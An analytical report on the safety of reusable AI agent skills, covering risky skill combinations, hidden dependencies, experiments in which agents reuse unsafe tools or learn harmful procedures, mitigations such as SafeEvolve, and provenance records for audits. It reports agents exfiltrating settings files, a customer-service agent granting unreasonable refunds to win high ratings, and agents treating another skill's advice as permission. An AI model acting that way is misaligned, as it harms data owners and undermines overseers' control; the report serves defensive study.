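Coarse labels can also hide a dangerous change, which the false-alarm rate doesn't measure. Suppose A had been labeled "query the accounts database" instead of "read customer accounts". The original A, which saved only totals, would have triggered a warning in combination with B from the first day. Somebody would have investigated, found nothing wrong and dismissed the warning. The revised A would have had the same label, so no new warning would have appeared on the day the rows went out.

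### When a model attempts the calls

Two skills that could cause harm together may never do so. Wang and colleagues tested whether models would act on 13 of the pairs they had found, all of which shared one popular note-taking skill and made it possible to download a file and run it. They directly asked models to download and run a file, with the usual permission prompts switched off. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, issued the download command in all 39 trials and the command to run the file in 36. They repeated the test under cleaner conditions, with nine trials per model. Haiku 4.5 issued both commands every time, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded the file without running it in eight trials and refused in one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine.

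The control experiment suggests that 39 out of 39 is not strong evidence that the combination is dangerous. Wang and colleagues sent the same request to six models from other developers and varied only the skills loaded. The models complied in 17 of 18 replies with no skills, 11 of 18 with the risky pair, and 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair. Loading the risky pair did not make these models more willing to comply, so they were apparently responding to the request. The control measured written replies, not tool calls, and it left out Haiku 4.5, so the combination may still have mattered for that model.

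We can learn little from either result about an accident like the one with A and B, because nobody asked for account rows to leave the company. The support agent had its usual task of posting the files in the folder, so even a model that refuses every harmful request would have had no reason to refuse that one. Experiments in which agents reuse saved components during ordinary work are closer to this situation.

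### How unplanned dependencies arise

Two components can usually do harm together only if something passes between them. SkillReact records which capabilities are present but doesn't check whether the skills ever exchange anything. Such a connection can form in several ways without anyone planning it.

One component may refer to another by name, as Anthropic's table skill refers to its upload skill. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 1.43 million public skills and found that 58.73% shared their name with at least one other. Skills with the same name nearly always had different files. An agent that follows a reference by name may therefore load a component that the reference's author never saw.

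Components can also interact through a shared file or setting. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) gives an example much like A and B. A backup skill copies access keys into an archive in a cache directory. A debugging skill by another author uploads recent files from the same directory, on the assumption that it contains only diagnostic files. In the paper's scenario, text planted by an outsider triggers the sequence, but the two skills depend on the directory in the same way even without an outsider.

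Two skills can be connected without sharing a file, which may make the connection even harder for a reviewer to find. When an agent uses one skill and then another, the first skill's output is still in its context (the text the model is working from). The agent can carry any of that text into the second skill, even if neither skill mentions the other.

Automatic updates create dependencies on versions that don't exist yet. Many skills install the current version of software packages, which are ready-made pieces of code from public catalogues. Jia and colleagues studied one such package, axios, because attackers had compromised it in an earlier incident. They found that 3,413 skills depended on it, 98% of them only through some other component. Their manual checks traced the exposure to installation instructions that named no version. Those instructions would not have kept out the compromised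 release, though this doesn't mean the skills ever received it.

The last kind is a behaviour that others have come to rely on. If A has always written its file by seven in the morning, a colleague may set another component to start at half past seven. A later change that makes A slower would break that component, although A's instructions never specified a time. B relied in the same way on the folder holding only totals. These dependencies are hard to count, because often the only evidence of them is that something has worked so far.

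### Declared and hidden dependencies

References to other skills, packages and services are easier to count, and Jia and colleagues did so on a large scale. They started from a snapshot of a catalogue of public GitHub skills from 6 June 2026, and wrote a program that looks for dependencies in a skill's metadata, instructions and scripts. Only 1.40% of the skills had a metadata field for declaring dependencies, while 36.60% had at least one direct dependency. About 22% used an outside service, 15% a software package and 9% another skill.

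The gap is too wide to be explained by the program's errors. Two researchers independently labelled 500 skills by hand. Compared with their labels, 92% of the dependencies the program reported were correct, and it found 98% of the dependencies that existed. Much of the gap arises because the format has no standard place to state what a skill relies on.

Some dependencies are also invisible to someone who reads the whole skill. Of the skills with dependencies, 22.42% acquired software packages only through other skills that they reused. In the most extreme case, a skill for designing websites in the style of Windows 95 names no packages and three other skills, but those skills and the ones they name in turn bring in 1,754 packages. Most skills are far from this extreme, and the median skill had half as many indirect dependencies as direct ones. A reviewer could usually follow the chain by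 hand, but can't tell from the first file whether it is short.

Jia and colleagues also searched for text patterns that are warning signs of security problems, though not confirmed faults, such as running code from a remote address. Depending on the type of problem, between 60% and 78% of the affected skills had the pattern only in a dependency. By contrast, security firms' public reports of malicious skills affected 194 skills, only 26 of them solely through a dependency. A reviewer would have had some chance of detecting the problem in the other 168 by reading the skill itself.

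Dependencies can also be circular. Among skills with dependencies, 30.41% had at least one loop somewhere in their network, and one suite about Bitcoin custody consists of 140 skills that refer to one another. Approving one skill in such a suite separately means little. But the suite may be easier to oversee than 140 unrelated skills, because somebody designed it as a whole and a reviewer can run the whole workflow.

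Jia and colleagues recommend that registries require a list of dependencies sorted by type, and that developers record the exact version and source of everything they reuse. This seems clearly worthwhile for references and packages, but it would not have revealed the link between A and B, because a shared folder is not a skill, package or service.

### Two findings in 1,587 skills

Gandhi and colleagues also tried to find the less visible connections. Their scanner matches the files and settings that one skill writes with those that another reads, follows calls by name, and can use a language model to suggest links that run through the agent's context. A possible weakness must then meet four conditions. One skill must produce some content, the next must use it to decide or act, the agent must be able to carry it across without the user choosing that particular content, and the result must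 exceed what the user authorised. On this view, approving two skills does not authorise every transfer of data between them. That fits the support team's position, since B was approved for posting totals.

They ran the scanner on 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories that contained any, and three analysts from outside the research team reviewed the results. They found two composite weaknesses involving four skills, none of which the scanner had flagged individually. One weakness pairs a skill that retrieves past conversations with one that sends Slack messages. The two share no file or setting and neither calls the other, so the fixed rules had not linked them, but the language model suggested a link. The other weakness pairs a feed monitor with a diagnostic skill that has access to a login token.

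In the same collection, the analysts confirmed 53 weaknesses within single skills, although they rated 41 of them low in severity. A company with little time for review would probably do better to review individual components first, though that can't catch everything.

The 1,587 skills form about 1.26 million pairs, so two findings is a far lower rate than SkillReact's 4%. The main reason is that the studies counted different things. The SkillReact auditor accepted a pair if both capabilities were real and some plausible workflow would lead to the risk. Gandhi and colleagues required a route that they could trace through the text of the skills to a result that nobody had authorised. The collections also differ, and skills in the most popular repositories may be better made than those in an open registry.

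Two is also a minimum, because the analysts saw only the candidates that the scanner had kept, and nobody has read all 1,587 skills to look for combinations it missed. On a benchmark of 1,325 sets of skills, the scanner missed 3 of the 668 risky sets and raised a false alarm on 9 of the 657 harmless ones. These error rates are low, but most of the benchmark consists of cases that researchers built to contain or lack a particular interaction, and real libraries are messier.

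Results on the same benchmark partly answer the objection that such checks raise too many false alarms. A language model that read the skills without a map of how they connect raised false alarms on 362 of the 657 harmless sets, or 55%, compared with just over 1% for the full scanner. On part of the benchmark, the fixed rules alone raised no false alarms but found only 54.7% of the risky sets. Adding links suggested by a model increased the share found to about 99%, with false alarms on 7% of the harmless sets. A final validation step cut the false alarms to 2.4% but also discarded a few correct detections. Many of the false alarms in a capability check therefore seem to come from not knowing what passes between the components, which tracing can partly show.

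The scanner looks for weaknesses that an outsider could exploit by planting text where an agent will read it, and the accident with A and B happened without an outsider. But one of the scanner's rules traces sensitive data through a shared file to a skill that sends data out, so it might well have found the link if somebody had configured it to treat customer accounts as sensitive.

### What changes after approval

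All these counts describe a collection at one moment. In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) followed 84,200 public skills on GitHub through 750,898 commits, or saved changes, between September 2025 and April 2026. After creation, 58.5% of the skills changed fewer than five times, and 4% changed more than 20 times. The study left out skills with three commits or fewer, so the typical public skill probably changes less often than the skills in the study.

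In 83.1% of cases, the next change to a skill came within a week. A reviewer who approves a skill on the day it appears has therefore probably approved a draft. It may be better to keep new components within the team that made them until the edits slow down, and to review them carefully then.

For this part of the study, Huang and colleagues used a language model to sort changes by type in 5,628 skills that people had revised often. The model agreed with human labels in 82% to 91% of cases, depending on the task. Steps for carrying out the task accounted for 18.6% of the changes, about four times the 4.7% for steps that verify the result. Verification steps are instructions to the agent to check its own work, such as comparing the invoice totals with the ledger. Only 35.2% of all the skills contained any, which partly explains why people so seldom revised them.

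About 18% of the changes fixed a mismatch between a skill and something outside it, such as a file format, an interface or a fact about the project. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring reliance on other people's behaviour, but it includes only mismatches that somebody noticed and fixed.

Changes meant to improve security had little measurable effect. Huang and colleagues ran two scanners on skills before and after 876 such commits. With one scanner, the number of serious warnings fell after 15.2% of the commits and rose after 12.5%. With the other, it fell after 10.8% and rose after 7.3%. For most commits it stayed the same. Some of the commits may have fixed problems that the scanners can't detect. Even so, a note that a revision improves security is a poor reason to approve it unread.

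Suppose each of the 40 components in the library changes four times. Reading every revision once, at three minutes each, takes eight hours. Checking each revised component against the other 39 at the same rate takes 312 hours, or about 70 if a program like SkillReact's first removes the pairs with no forbidden set.

### A company's own library

Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues studied only public skills, and the other two collections were also public. A company's library may be safer in some respects because few of its authors are malicious, the company can keep names unique, and a reviewer with a question can usually find the person who knows the answer. But colleagues' components routinely share databases, folders and logins, whereas skills that strangers publish on GitHub rarely write to the same folder. Connections like the one between A and B are therefore probably more common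 inside a company than in any of these collections, though nobody has published a count.

SkillReact's check also assumes that one agent has loaded both components. In the invented company, the finance agent runs A and the support agent runs B, but neither has both, so a check at installation would have found nothing wrong with either agent. To catch the problem, the check would have to cover everything that reads or writes the folder, whichever agent runs it. Wang and colleagues also suggest asking the user to confirm whenever data moves from a skill that reads files to an unrelated one that sends data out. That would also miss the transfer if the software watches one session at a time, because the rows left the finance agent's session as an ordinary file.

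Unlike a public registry, a company controls the folder, so it can log which components write to it and which read from it, and review only those together. If six of the 40 components use the folder, they form 15 pairs, one of which is A and B. Reviewing all 15 takes 45 minutes at the earlier pace of three minutes a pair. This review would still miss anything an agent carries from one component to another in its context.

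## Experiments on agents that save and reuse their own work

Researchers have tested what agents do when something in their library nearly fits a new task. They give agents a sequence of tasks in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), let them keep what they write, and check what they do with it later. Counts of public skills don't show this behavior, only which components an agent could combine.

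### A tool written for one task and used on another

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and the agent could write and keep a tool for it. The second looked much the same but needed more care, for example because the new archive might contain a file path that leads outside the folder. Each pair targeted a different type of software weakness. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the agent had handled the second task unsafely.

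The researchers also wrote five more realistic cases by hand. In one, an agent writes a tool that finds personal details in customer records, working from a fixed list of details such as names and phone numbers. Later it uses the same tool, unchanged, to remove personal details from medical records. The tool leaves in patients' ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify someone. A reviewer could have read every line of the tool and correctly approved it for customer records.

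In the 25 pairs, the eight models handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The paper's introduction gives "over 76%" as if it were the general result, but 76% is the highest rate for any one model. Each pair is worth four percentage points, so only five pairs separate the best model from the worst.

The judge also sorted the failures by cause. On average, the tool itself was flawed in 34.5% of cases. In another 31%, the tool was secure but the agent used it unsafely, usually by leaving out a check. So even a perfect review of every new tool would have left nearly half of the unsafe results in place.

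It is less clear how much of this comes from reuse, because the results table has no comparison with an agent that wrote fresh code for the second task, and models often write insecure code even without reusing any. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) reports unsafe code patterns even in tools that agents had generated to enforce safety.

Agents did worse with other people's code. Shao and colleagues prepared 371 samples of popular GitHub projects with hidden malicious code and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The six models tested refused 0.27% to 7.28% of the time. When the agents were instructed to assess the project's safety first, refusals rose to about 69% for the two models with reported results.

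These are results on models from 2024 and 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) ran both tests on eleven newer models, which are at least a generation old by now. When agents used their own tools, the unsafe rate ranged from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro, and averaged 43%. With malicious projects, the agents went ahead in 82% to 95% of cases. The newer models are probably somewhat safer with their own tools, but 25 cases are too few to show by how much. The report also gives an unsafe rate of zero before agents could save tools, which is true by definition because the report counts a failure only if the agent reused a saved tool.

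A safety reminder in the prompt had very different effects in the two tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went ahead with 86% of the malicious projects without the reminder and 3% with it, but its unsafe rate with its own tools stayed at 40%. Across the ten models that got the reminder, the average unsafe rate with self-made tools fell only from 43% to 35%, and Kimi K2 did worse with the reminder. An agent can find hidden malicious code once it has been told to look, but a tool it wrote in good faith may contain nothing suspicious, and the problem appears only when someone compares the tool with the new task.

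Neither study had a person check a tool before an agent reused it. Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new tool and having a model check it again whenever an agent reuses it in a new context, but they did not test this. The second check might have caught the problem with the medical records. Every case in both task sets contains a hazard, so the rates measure how agents handle hazards, not how often a company's agents will encounter one.

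These experiments lack a human reviewer partly because of what the field studies. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, define a self-evolving agent as one that changes itself without a person approving each step. However, *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) lists human review among the checks a new skill may face, and names a platform that uses it.

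### How an unsafe success becomes a skill

An agent can also learn a bad procedure from a task that seemed to go well. In another of Shao and colleagues' experiments, a simulated customer-service agent stored its experiences over 100 rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began treating refunds as a way to get high ratings.

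In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in skills. In their example, a user asks a coding agent to add a script that sends local settings files to a team address, and to save the script as the standard set-up. The agent does so, and its learning software turns the run into a skill. Many tasks later, somebody asks only for the standard set-up on a new copy of the project. The agent finds the skill and follows it, adding a script that sends the settings files to an outside address. Without the saved skill, the agent handles the same request safely.

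The harm carries over only if the agent writes the unsafe procedure into a skill, a later task retrieves that skill, and the agent then acts on it. Mao and colleagues call these steps the authoring, retrieval and execution gates, though the agent does not pause at any of them for a person's approval.

To observe each step separately, the researchers built 25 episodes of 21 tasks. In each episode, three blocks of malicious tasks alternate with three blocks of related harmless ones, and each block has three tasks. The learning software updates the skill library after every block. The episode ends with three harmless tasks in a new session. Every task starts in a new container and a new conversation, so only the library carries over. The researchers had checked that an agent with no saved skills did the harmless tasks safely, so any harm on those tasks should have come through the library.

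The study tested four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) with each of five methods of learning skills, and also tested Hermes with its built-in method, for a total of 21 combinations. All four agents ran on one model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the results for Claude Code and Codex do not come from Anthropic's or OpenAI's models.

In all 21 combinations, the agent wrote unsafe skills. In 19 of them it retrieved an unsafe skill in the new session, and in 15 it caused harm there (14 according to a second judge). Averaged over the combinations, the agent caused harm in 13.1% of new-session tasks. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the rate fell to 1.5%.

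Harm in the new session depended heavily on the learning method. Across the four agents, it ranged from 25.3% to 30.7% with EvoSkill and from 14.7% to 29.3% with AutoSkill, and it was zero for all four with SkillOpt. On OpenClaw, however, SkillOpt wrote very general unsafe skills that the agent happened not to retrieve in the new session's three tasks. A company may keep its library for years, which would give agents many more chances to retrieve such skills.

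Unsafe skill libraries were often useful. In 12 of the 15 combinations that caused harm, the agent also completed more of the new session's harmless tasks than it did without learned skills. Colleagues would have good reason to like a skill from such a library, so the traction Anthropic looks for would not show that it was unsafe.

In two combinations that the researchers examined more closely, three malicious tasks were enough to raise the rate of harm in the new session from 16.0% to 35.3%, and nine raised it to 41.3%. The 16.0% starting rate seems inconsistent with the near-zero rates for agents without learned skills, so the size of the increase is less certain than its direction. Mixing harmless tasks into the same updates barely reduced the harm, because the agent kept the unsafe step in the skill while improving the rest.

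Nobody reviewed the skills before agents used them. On OpenClaw, with EvoSkill and AutoSkill, a judge model rated 37% of the skills unsafe. It also rated how legitimate the unsafe steps would look to a reviewer, and the average was 3.94 on a scale from 1 to 5. That score is a model's estimate of how people would see the steps. Three human annotators labeled about 100 skills and 450 runs, but only to check the judges. The second judge agreed with the annotators' majority on 94% of the runs.

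The 13% is not a forecast for a company, because half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious, far more than in any ordinary workplace. The model also carried out between 44% and 65% of the malicious tasks before it had learned anything, and a model that refused them would have no unsafe successes to save. On the other hand, each library served one agent in one episode, so the experiment could not show what worries companies most about a shared registry, which is that another team's agent might pick up an unsafe skill without knowing where it came from.

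The fall to 1.5% is also relevant to the example of components A and B, in which nobody had asked for anything malicious. The experiment found little harm in comparable conditions, but its harmless tasks were ones that a clean agent had already done safely, so it was not designed to produce the kind of accident in that example.

### What SafeEvolve changed

Mao and colleagues then built a safeguard, SafeEvolve, which acts when agents write skills and when they reuse them. When the learning software proposes a skill, one model reads the skill and its lineage, gives it a risk score and marks the unsafe passages. Another model may delete or narrow those passages but may not add text. The edited skill replaces the original only if it still loads and has a lower risk score.

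During later tasks, the library ranks skills by estimated usefulness and risk. If a task ends in harm, SafeEvolve counts it against every skill that the agent retrieved, and it retires a skill once the evidence against it passes a threshold. This links an outcome to the skills behind it, as a company would need to do before recalling a bad component. The method works only if the harm is detected, and when B posted the account rows, the run would have looked like any other successful post.

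A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, tries to protect useful skills. It accepts a repair only if the repaired skill still works on a small set of harmless tasks. Otherwise, it quarantines the original skill, which can be restored later.

The researchers compared these with existing protections on OpenClaw, including SecureClaw, which audits the agent's set-up against fixed rules. The figures below are averages of the results with EvoSkill and AutoSkill. The last three columns refer to the new session.

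| | Unsafe share of skills written | Tasks that retrieved an unsafe skill | Tasks with harm | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 37.4% | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SecureClaw | 22.5% | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 18.8% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 19.3% | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

Across 150 new-session tasks, SafeEvolve reduced the number in which harm occurred from 32 to 6. The share of completed tasks also fell by 12.7 points in the new session, where an agent has only the finished library to rely on. The paper's abstract says usefulness stayed within 0.4 points, but that figure refers to the learning phase. SafeEvolve-UP recovered most of the 12.7-point loss and allowed harm in two more tasks.

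SecureClaw did surprisingly well in the comparison. It allowed harm in 7 of the 150 tasks, one more than SafeEvolve and one fewer than SafeEvolve-UP, and agents completed more tasks with it than with either. The paper's separate table on the trade-off between safety and usefulness omits SecureClaw. The stronger argument for SafeEvolve is that it leaves fewer unsafe skills in circulation, which could matter a good deal in a library that many agents keep using.

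When the researchers switched off the part of SafeEvolve that retires skills, agents caused harm in only two more tasks out of 150 and completed 30 more tasks. But they also retrieved unsafe skills twice as often, so some of the harm from keeping those skills might appear only later.

SafeEvolve has no human approval step and holds nothing for review. If the basic version can't repair a risky skill, the original enters the library with the audit attached. A company could instead send those skills to a human reviewer. This would be less work than reviewing every skill, and the risky passages would already be marked. The study did not test whether people would decide well with that help.

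### When harmless skills meet in one task

In the experiments so far, the saved component was often itself faulty. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) looks at skills that seem safe individually. The danger comes from combining them, as with the forbidden sets of capabilities described earlier, but here an agent had to carry out the combination. A run counted as harmful only if the agent changed something in the simulated environment, not if it merely talked about a risky action.

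The researchers tested three ways in which one skill can affect the next. In the first, a skill that can only look things up finds a target, such as a file or a device, and a second skill acts on it. In the second, a skill that reviews other skills gives a favourable verdict, and the agent then decides whether to install something harmful. In the third, a skill gives advice about a risky request, and the agent then approves or rejects the request.

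| What passes between the skills | Cases | Harmful result without it | Harmful result with it | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A target to act on | 150 | 0% to 1.4% | 33.6% | 0% to 91.5% |
| A favourable review | 401 | 1.1% | 83.9% | 25.2% to 100% |
| Advice on a request | 118 | 15.7% | 34.0% | 7.3% to 88.4% |

Results varied widely between models. In the first test, when the instructions left it up to the model whether to combine the skills, Claude Opus 4.5 never completed a harmful chain, while GPT-5.5 completed one in 48.1% of runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 91.5%. Explicit instructions to use both skills raised the average only to 35.9%, so models that were willing to combine the skills mostly did so without being told. A company can't assume that a pair of components is safe because one model used them safely, especially if agents running on other models load from the same registry.

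The low rates for single skills are less informative than they look, because a skill that can only look things up can't change anything and so could not have failed this test. The 33.6% is still meaningful, because the models could have declined to connect the two skills, and several nearly always did.

The favourable review had the strongest effect. Four of the five models never installed the harmful skill without it, but when it was present, all except Claude Opus 4.6, which usually held back, installed the skill at least 96% of the time. The agents treated a review saying that one skill seemed safe as a reason to trust the installation that followed. The status "approved" in a company registry is a similar signal, and an agent that reads only the status can't tell whether a person studied the component.

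Advice had a weaker effect, but it bears more directly on approval gates. Xie and colleagues give examples such as "the risk is acceptable under the stated policy", which is an opinion about a request that nobody with authority over it has approved. An agent that treats this opinion as permission has let one skill authorise the next. Agents approved 34.0% of the risky requests when they saw strongly worded advice of this kind, up from 15.7% when they saw only unrelated material.

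Most of the increase, though, came from an ordinary description of the task, which raised approvals to 27.0% without any advising skill. In the 52 cases where the researchers could also test an adviser that reported plain findings, agents approved 18.4% of requests with that adviser, 35.1% with the task description alone, and 39.6% with strongly worded advice. A skill that reports its findings without judging whether the risk is acceptable may therefore do little harm, and might even make agents more careful. Fifty-two cases are too few to rely on, but a company could apply this with little effort by having reviewers look for skills that judge whether an action is allowed.

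The experiment had no step where a person approved the agent's actions. In the third test the agent itself was the approver, so the results concern automated reviewers more than people. The files, services and skill market were also mock. Many companies have permission systems that would block some of these actions whatever the agent concluded, and the researchers acknowledge that their tests leave out such policies. The study can show that agents carry targets, trust and apparent permission over from one skill to another, but not how often a company's own skills would give them the opportunity to do so.

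### What agents gain from reuse

The evidence that reuse helps agents is fairly good, though uneven. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skills that people had selected for those tasks. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. The gain on ordinary work is probably smaller, because the researchers dropped candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

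In the three combinations where the researchers had agents write their own skills, pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than for agents with no skills. The agents sometimes failed to find the skills they had written, put effort into writing that they could have put into the task, or followed instructions that were wrong but stated confidently.

Other results are more favourable to agent-made skills. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) found that a system that writes, tests and manages its own skills did better with them than with none, but not as well as with human-written ones. *Skill∞* (2026) used 83 SkillsBench tasks and a newer model, GPT-6 Luna. Skills that the agent wrote without further optimisation again did worse than none, with a pass rate of 42.9% against 45.5%. Human-curated skills reached 56.4%, and skills that the system had repeatedly optimised reached 60.7%. On the nine finance tasks,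 however, the optimised skills reached only 26.7%, against 37.8% for the human-curated ones. So agents can now produce very useful skills, but their untested first drafts are poor candidates for a shared library.

*SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on which experience should be allowed to change the library. Some of the researchers work for MemTensor, a technology company. After each task, their system divides the agent's run into subtasks, each with one objective and one way of telling whether it succeeded. It then records any evidence of success, what the agent discovered that others could reuse, and whether the result came from a skill, the agent's own exploration or the environment.

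The system may change its set of skills only when a successful subtask produces a reusable discovery. It combines discoveries that support the same change into a single edit. If a discovery extends a skill that the agent actually used, the system makes the smallest edit it can justify. If the discovery is separate from existing skills, the system creates a new one. It makes no change when the evidence is weak or redundant. It keeps failed runs on file for diagnosis but can't use them to alter a skill.

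The tests used Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of 89 command-line tasks, and 731 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents repair code in realistic software projects. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with the same agent without skills, for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 in that order.

| Library | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Built up during the test | +2.6, +1.1, +0.9 | +2.7, +2.6, +1.2 |
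| Built earlier from related tasks | +7.8, +5.8, +1.4 | Not tested |
| 10,000 curated public skills | +3.7, +4.0, −1.7 | −3.4, +1.5, −2.3 |

A library built from the agent's own experience helped in every case, but only modestly, and it helped the strongest model least. GPT-5.5 already solved 79.8% of the Terminal-Bench tasks without skills. Two simpler methods of learning from experience made GPT-5.5 worse on both benchmarks. The large collection of public skills helped in three cases and hurt in three, so a larger collection is not necessarily more useful.

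Averages can also hide losses on some tasks. With the library built during the test, GPT-5.2 improved on medium-difficulty Terminal-Bench tasks but fell from 40.7% to 34.0% on the hard ones. Liu and colleagues found that results depended on how the agent received the skills. When they gave agents the whole library on hard tasks, the losses on some tasks were twice as large as the gains on others. When a separate agent first searched the library and picked a few relevant skills, the gains and losses balanced. With the older library, the gains were larger than the losses even without this selection step, and adding it increased the gains and reduced the losses.

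No person approved changes to the library in these tests. The benchmarks also supplied an automatic check of whether the work was correct, which companies often lack. An agent repairing code can run the project's tests, but the finance team's agent has no test for whether customers' account rows belong in a shared folder. SkillsVote distinguishes results that the environment can confirm from those that depend on human judgment, so a company can at least see which changes rest on weaker evidence.

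Mao and colleagues ran SkillsVote, among other methods, on their malicious tasks. By the second judge's count, a SkillsVote library raised Claude Code's completion rate on harmless new-session tasks from 27% to 61%, and the agent caused harm in 16% of these tasks. With OpenClaw, completion rose from 24% to 33%, and the agent caused harm in 4% of the tasks. SkillOpt raised Claude Code's completion rate less, to 45%, with harm in just over 1% of the tasks.

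SkillsVote's rules help explain this. They require that something worked and that other tasks could use it, and a script that sends settings files to an outside address can meet both conditions. A company using such a system could also require that somebody with authority over the data had permitted what the agent did. An automatic test could rarely confirm that permission, but the owner of the data often could, and would need to see only what the new skill reads and where it sends the result.

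## Provenance records and what an auditor can reconstruct

If nobody asks the owner of the customer accounts in time, the rows reach the supplier and an auditor has to work out how. Probably nobody was watching the agents work, so how much the auditor can reconstruct depends on what the company's software recorded at the time.

### What goes into the record

A useful record starts by identifying the exact content of the component. A version number is not enough, because an agent can change a script without changing its version number. A content hash, a short code calculated from the files themselves, is more reliable because in practice any change to the files produces a different hash. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, describes SkillFortify, a tool that stores a 256-bit hash of every installed skill in a lockfile, a list of exact versions.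 The installer later recalculates each hash. If it differs from the stored one, either the skill has changed since the tool made the lockfile or the lockfile is damaged.

If a company ties each approval to a hash, a component's approval lapses as soon as an agent edits the component, even if nobody notices the edit. But the hash covers only the files in the component's folder. A skill can behave differently with the same hash if it reads a log of its own earlier runs, installs the current release of a software package, or is used by an agent that has moved to another model.

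The rest of the record connects that content to people, data and events. For the revised A it might contain the following:

| Part of the record | Entry for the revised A |
|---|---|
| Content hash | A new code, different from the one the finance team approved |
| Author | The finance team's agent, with the name and version of its model |
| Inputs | The earlier A and a colleague's request for more detail |
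| Dependencies | The accounts database and the shared folder |
| Human approval | None for this hash |
| Runs | Every run that loaded this hash, with the agent, the time, and the files read and written |

PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is a standard vocabulary for such records. It has three basic classes: an entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process that uses or generates data, and an agent is whoever or whatever is responsible. People count as agents in PROV, so the word is broader there than in the rest of this discussion. In PROV terms, a run of A is an activity that used the invoices and generated the totals file.

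*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to cover what is specific to language models: prompts, responses, the model and its settings, and each tool call. Once a programmer marks a tool's code, the software captures the inputs and outputs of every call, but a tool without the marker leaves no such record. A wrapper around the model captures the prompts and responses. This is better than asking an agent to describe its own work, because the agent might leave something out. For each agent, the software records only an ID and a name. The provenance model has room for the versions of tools, but an auditor using the software as described would not find the hash of A.

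### The lineage of the supplier's file

With a full record, the auditor can draw the lineage of the post. Here v1 is the version of A that the finance team approved, and v2 is the revised version.

```
A v1 + colleague's request           ->  revision  ->  A v2
A v2 + invoices + customer accounts  ->  run of A  ->  invoice file
B v1 + invoice file                  ->  run of B  ->  post to supplier
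```

Each line is one activity, with its inputs on the left and its output on the right. This graph connects A and B through the invoice file, which a graph of calls would not do.

A cautious rule for reading such a graph is that a new file inherits the ancestry of every input, whether or not anyone can show that the input affected it. The ancestry of an item y is then

anc(y) = ⋃ ({x} ∪ anc(x)), taken over every input x of y.

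The component that did the work counts as an input, so the later post's ancestry includes the invoice file, B v1, A v2, the invoices, the customer accounts, A v1 and the colleague's request. Leaving aside how the first versions of A and B were made, the earlier post's ancestry has only four items: that day's file, B v1, A v1 and the invoices. An automatic rule against sending out anything descended from customer accounts would have allowed the earlier post and stopped the later one. A company could also show the ancestry to the person at an approval gate.

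The rule is cautious because the software can detect that A read the accounts, but not which parts of them ended up in the file. Applied strictly, the rule also treats everything an agent has read in a session as an input to whatever the agent writes later, which would catch some of the transfers between skills that leave no shared file.

The drawback is that the labels spread. An average calculated from customer accounts gets the same label as the account rows, and after a few months most of the finance team's files may carry it. Somebody with authority over the data then has to clear certain outputs for release. That clearance should also apply to only one hash, because a clearance for "A's output" would have covered the revised A too.

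The software also has to record which tables A read, or preferably which fields. If it notes only that A opened the accounts database, both versions of A have the same ancestry and the auditor can't tell the two posts apart.

### Which runs, what else, and who approved it

The auditor first needs a list of every run that used the revised A, since the rows may have gone to other places too. A list of installed skills is not enough. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills that are available to an agent, skills it can select, and skills active in a run. If twelve agents have the revised A installed and only three have activated it, the auditor can concentrate on those three.

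Xia and colleagues propose a record for this purpose called a runtime skill bill of materials. For one run, it lists the skills that the host exposed, selected, activated or excluded, with their versions and sources. It also lists the permission decisions that applied and any links between the skills. A company can write the list during the run or assemble it later from logs that share identifiers.

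Existing products do not make this reconstruction easy. Xia and colleagues examined the documentation and code of eight agent systems in October 2026. Claude Code and Codex can log which skill took part in a run, which permissions applied and what the tools returned, but their event formats omit the skill's revision. An auditor could see that a skill ran on Tuesday but would have to infer the revision from update times. GitHub's Copilot CLI keeps the content of the loaded skill, so an auditor could compare it with the approved version. For the other five systems, the researchers could not establish the full connection between skill, decision and result.

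A log entry showing that an agent loaded a skill is also weak evidence that the agent followed the skill's instructions. This matters less for A, because the record includes the file it wrote, but many skills consist mainly of advice.

To find out what else depends on the revised A, the auditor follows the links forward from it. SkillFortify uses declared dependencies to find every skill that relies on one with a known flaw, directly or through others. It would find a monthly report that declares a dependency on A but would miss B, which doesn't declare one. The lineage graph leads to B through the invoice file, and would also lead to a cash forecast if the treasury team's agent had read the same file.

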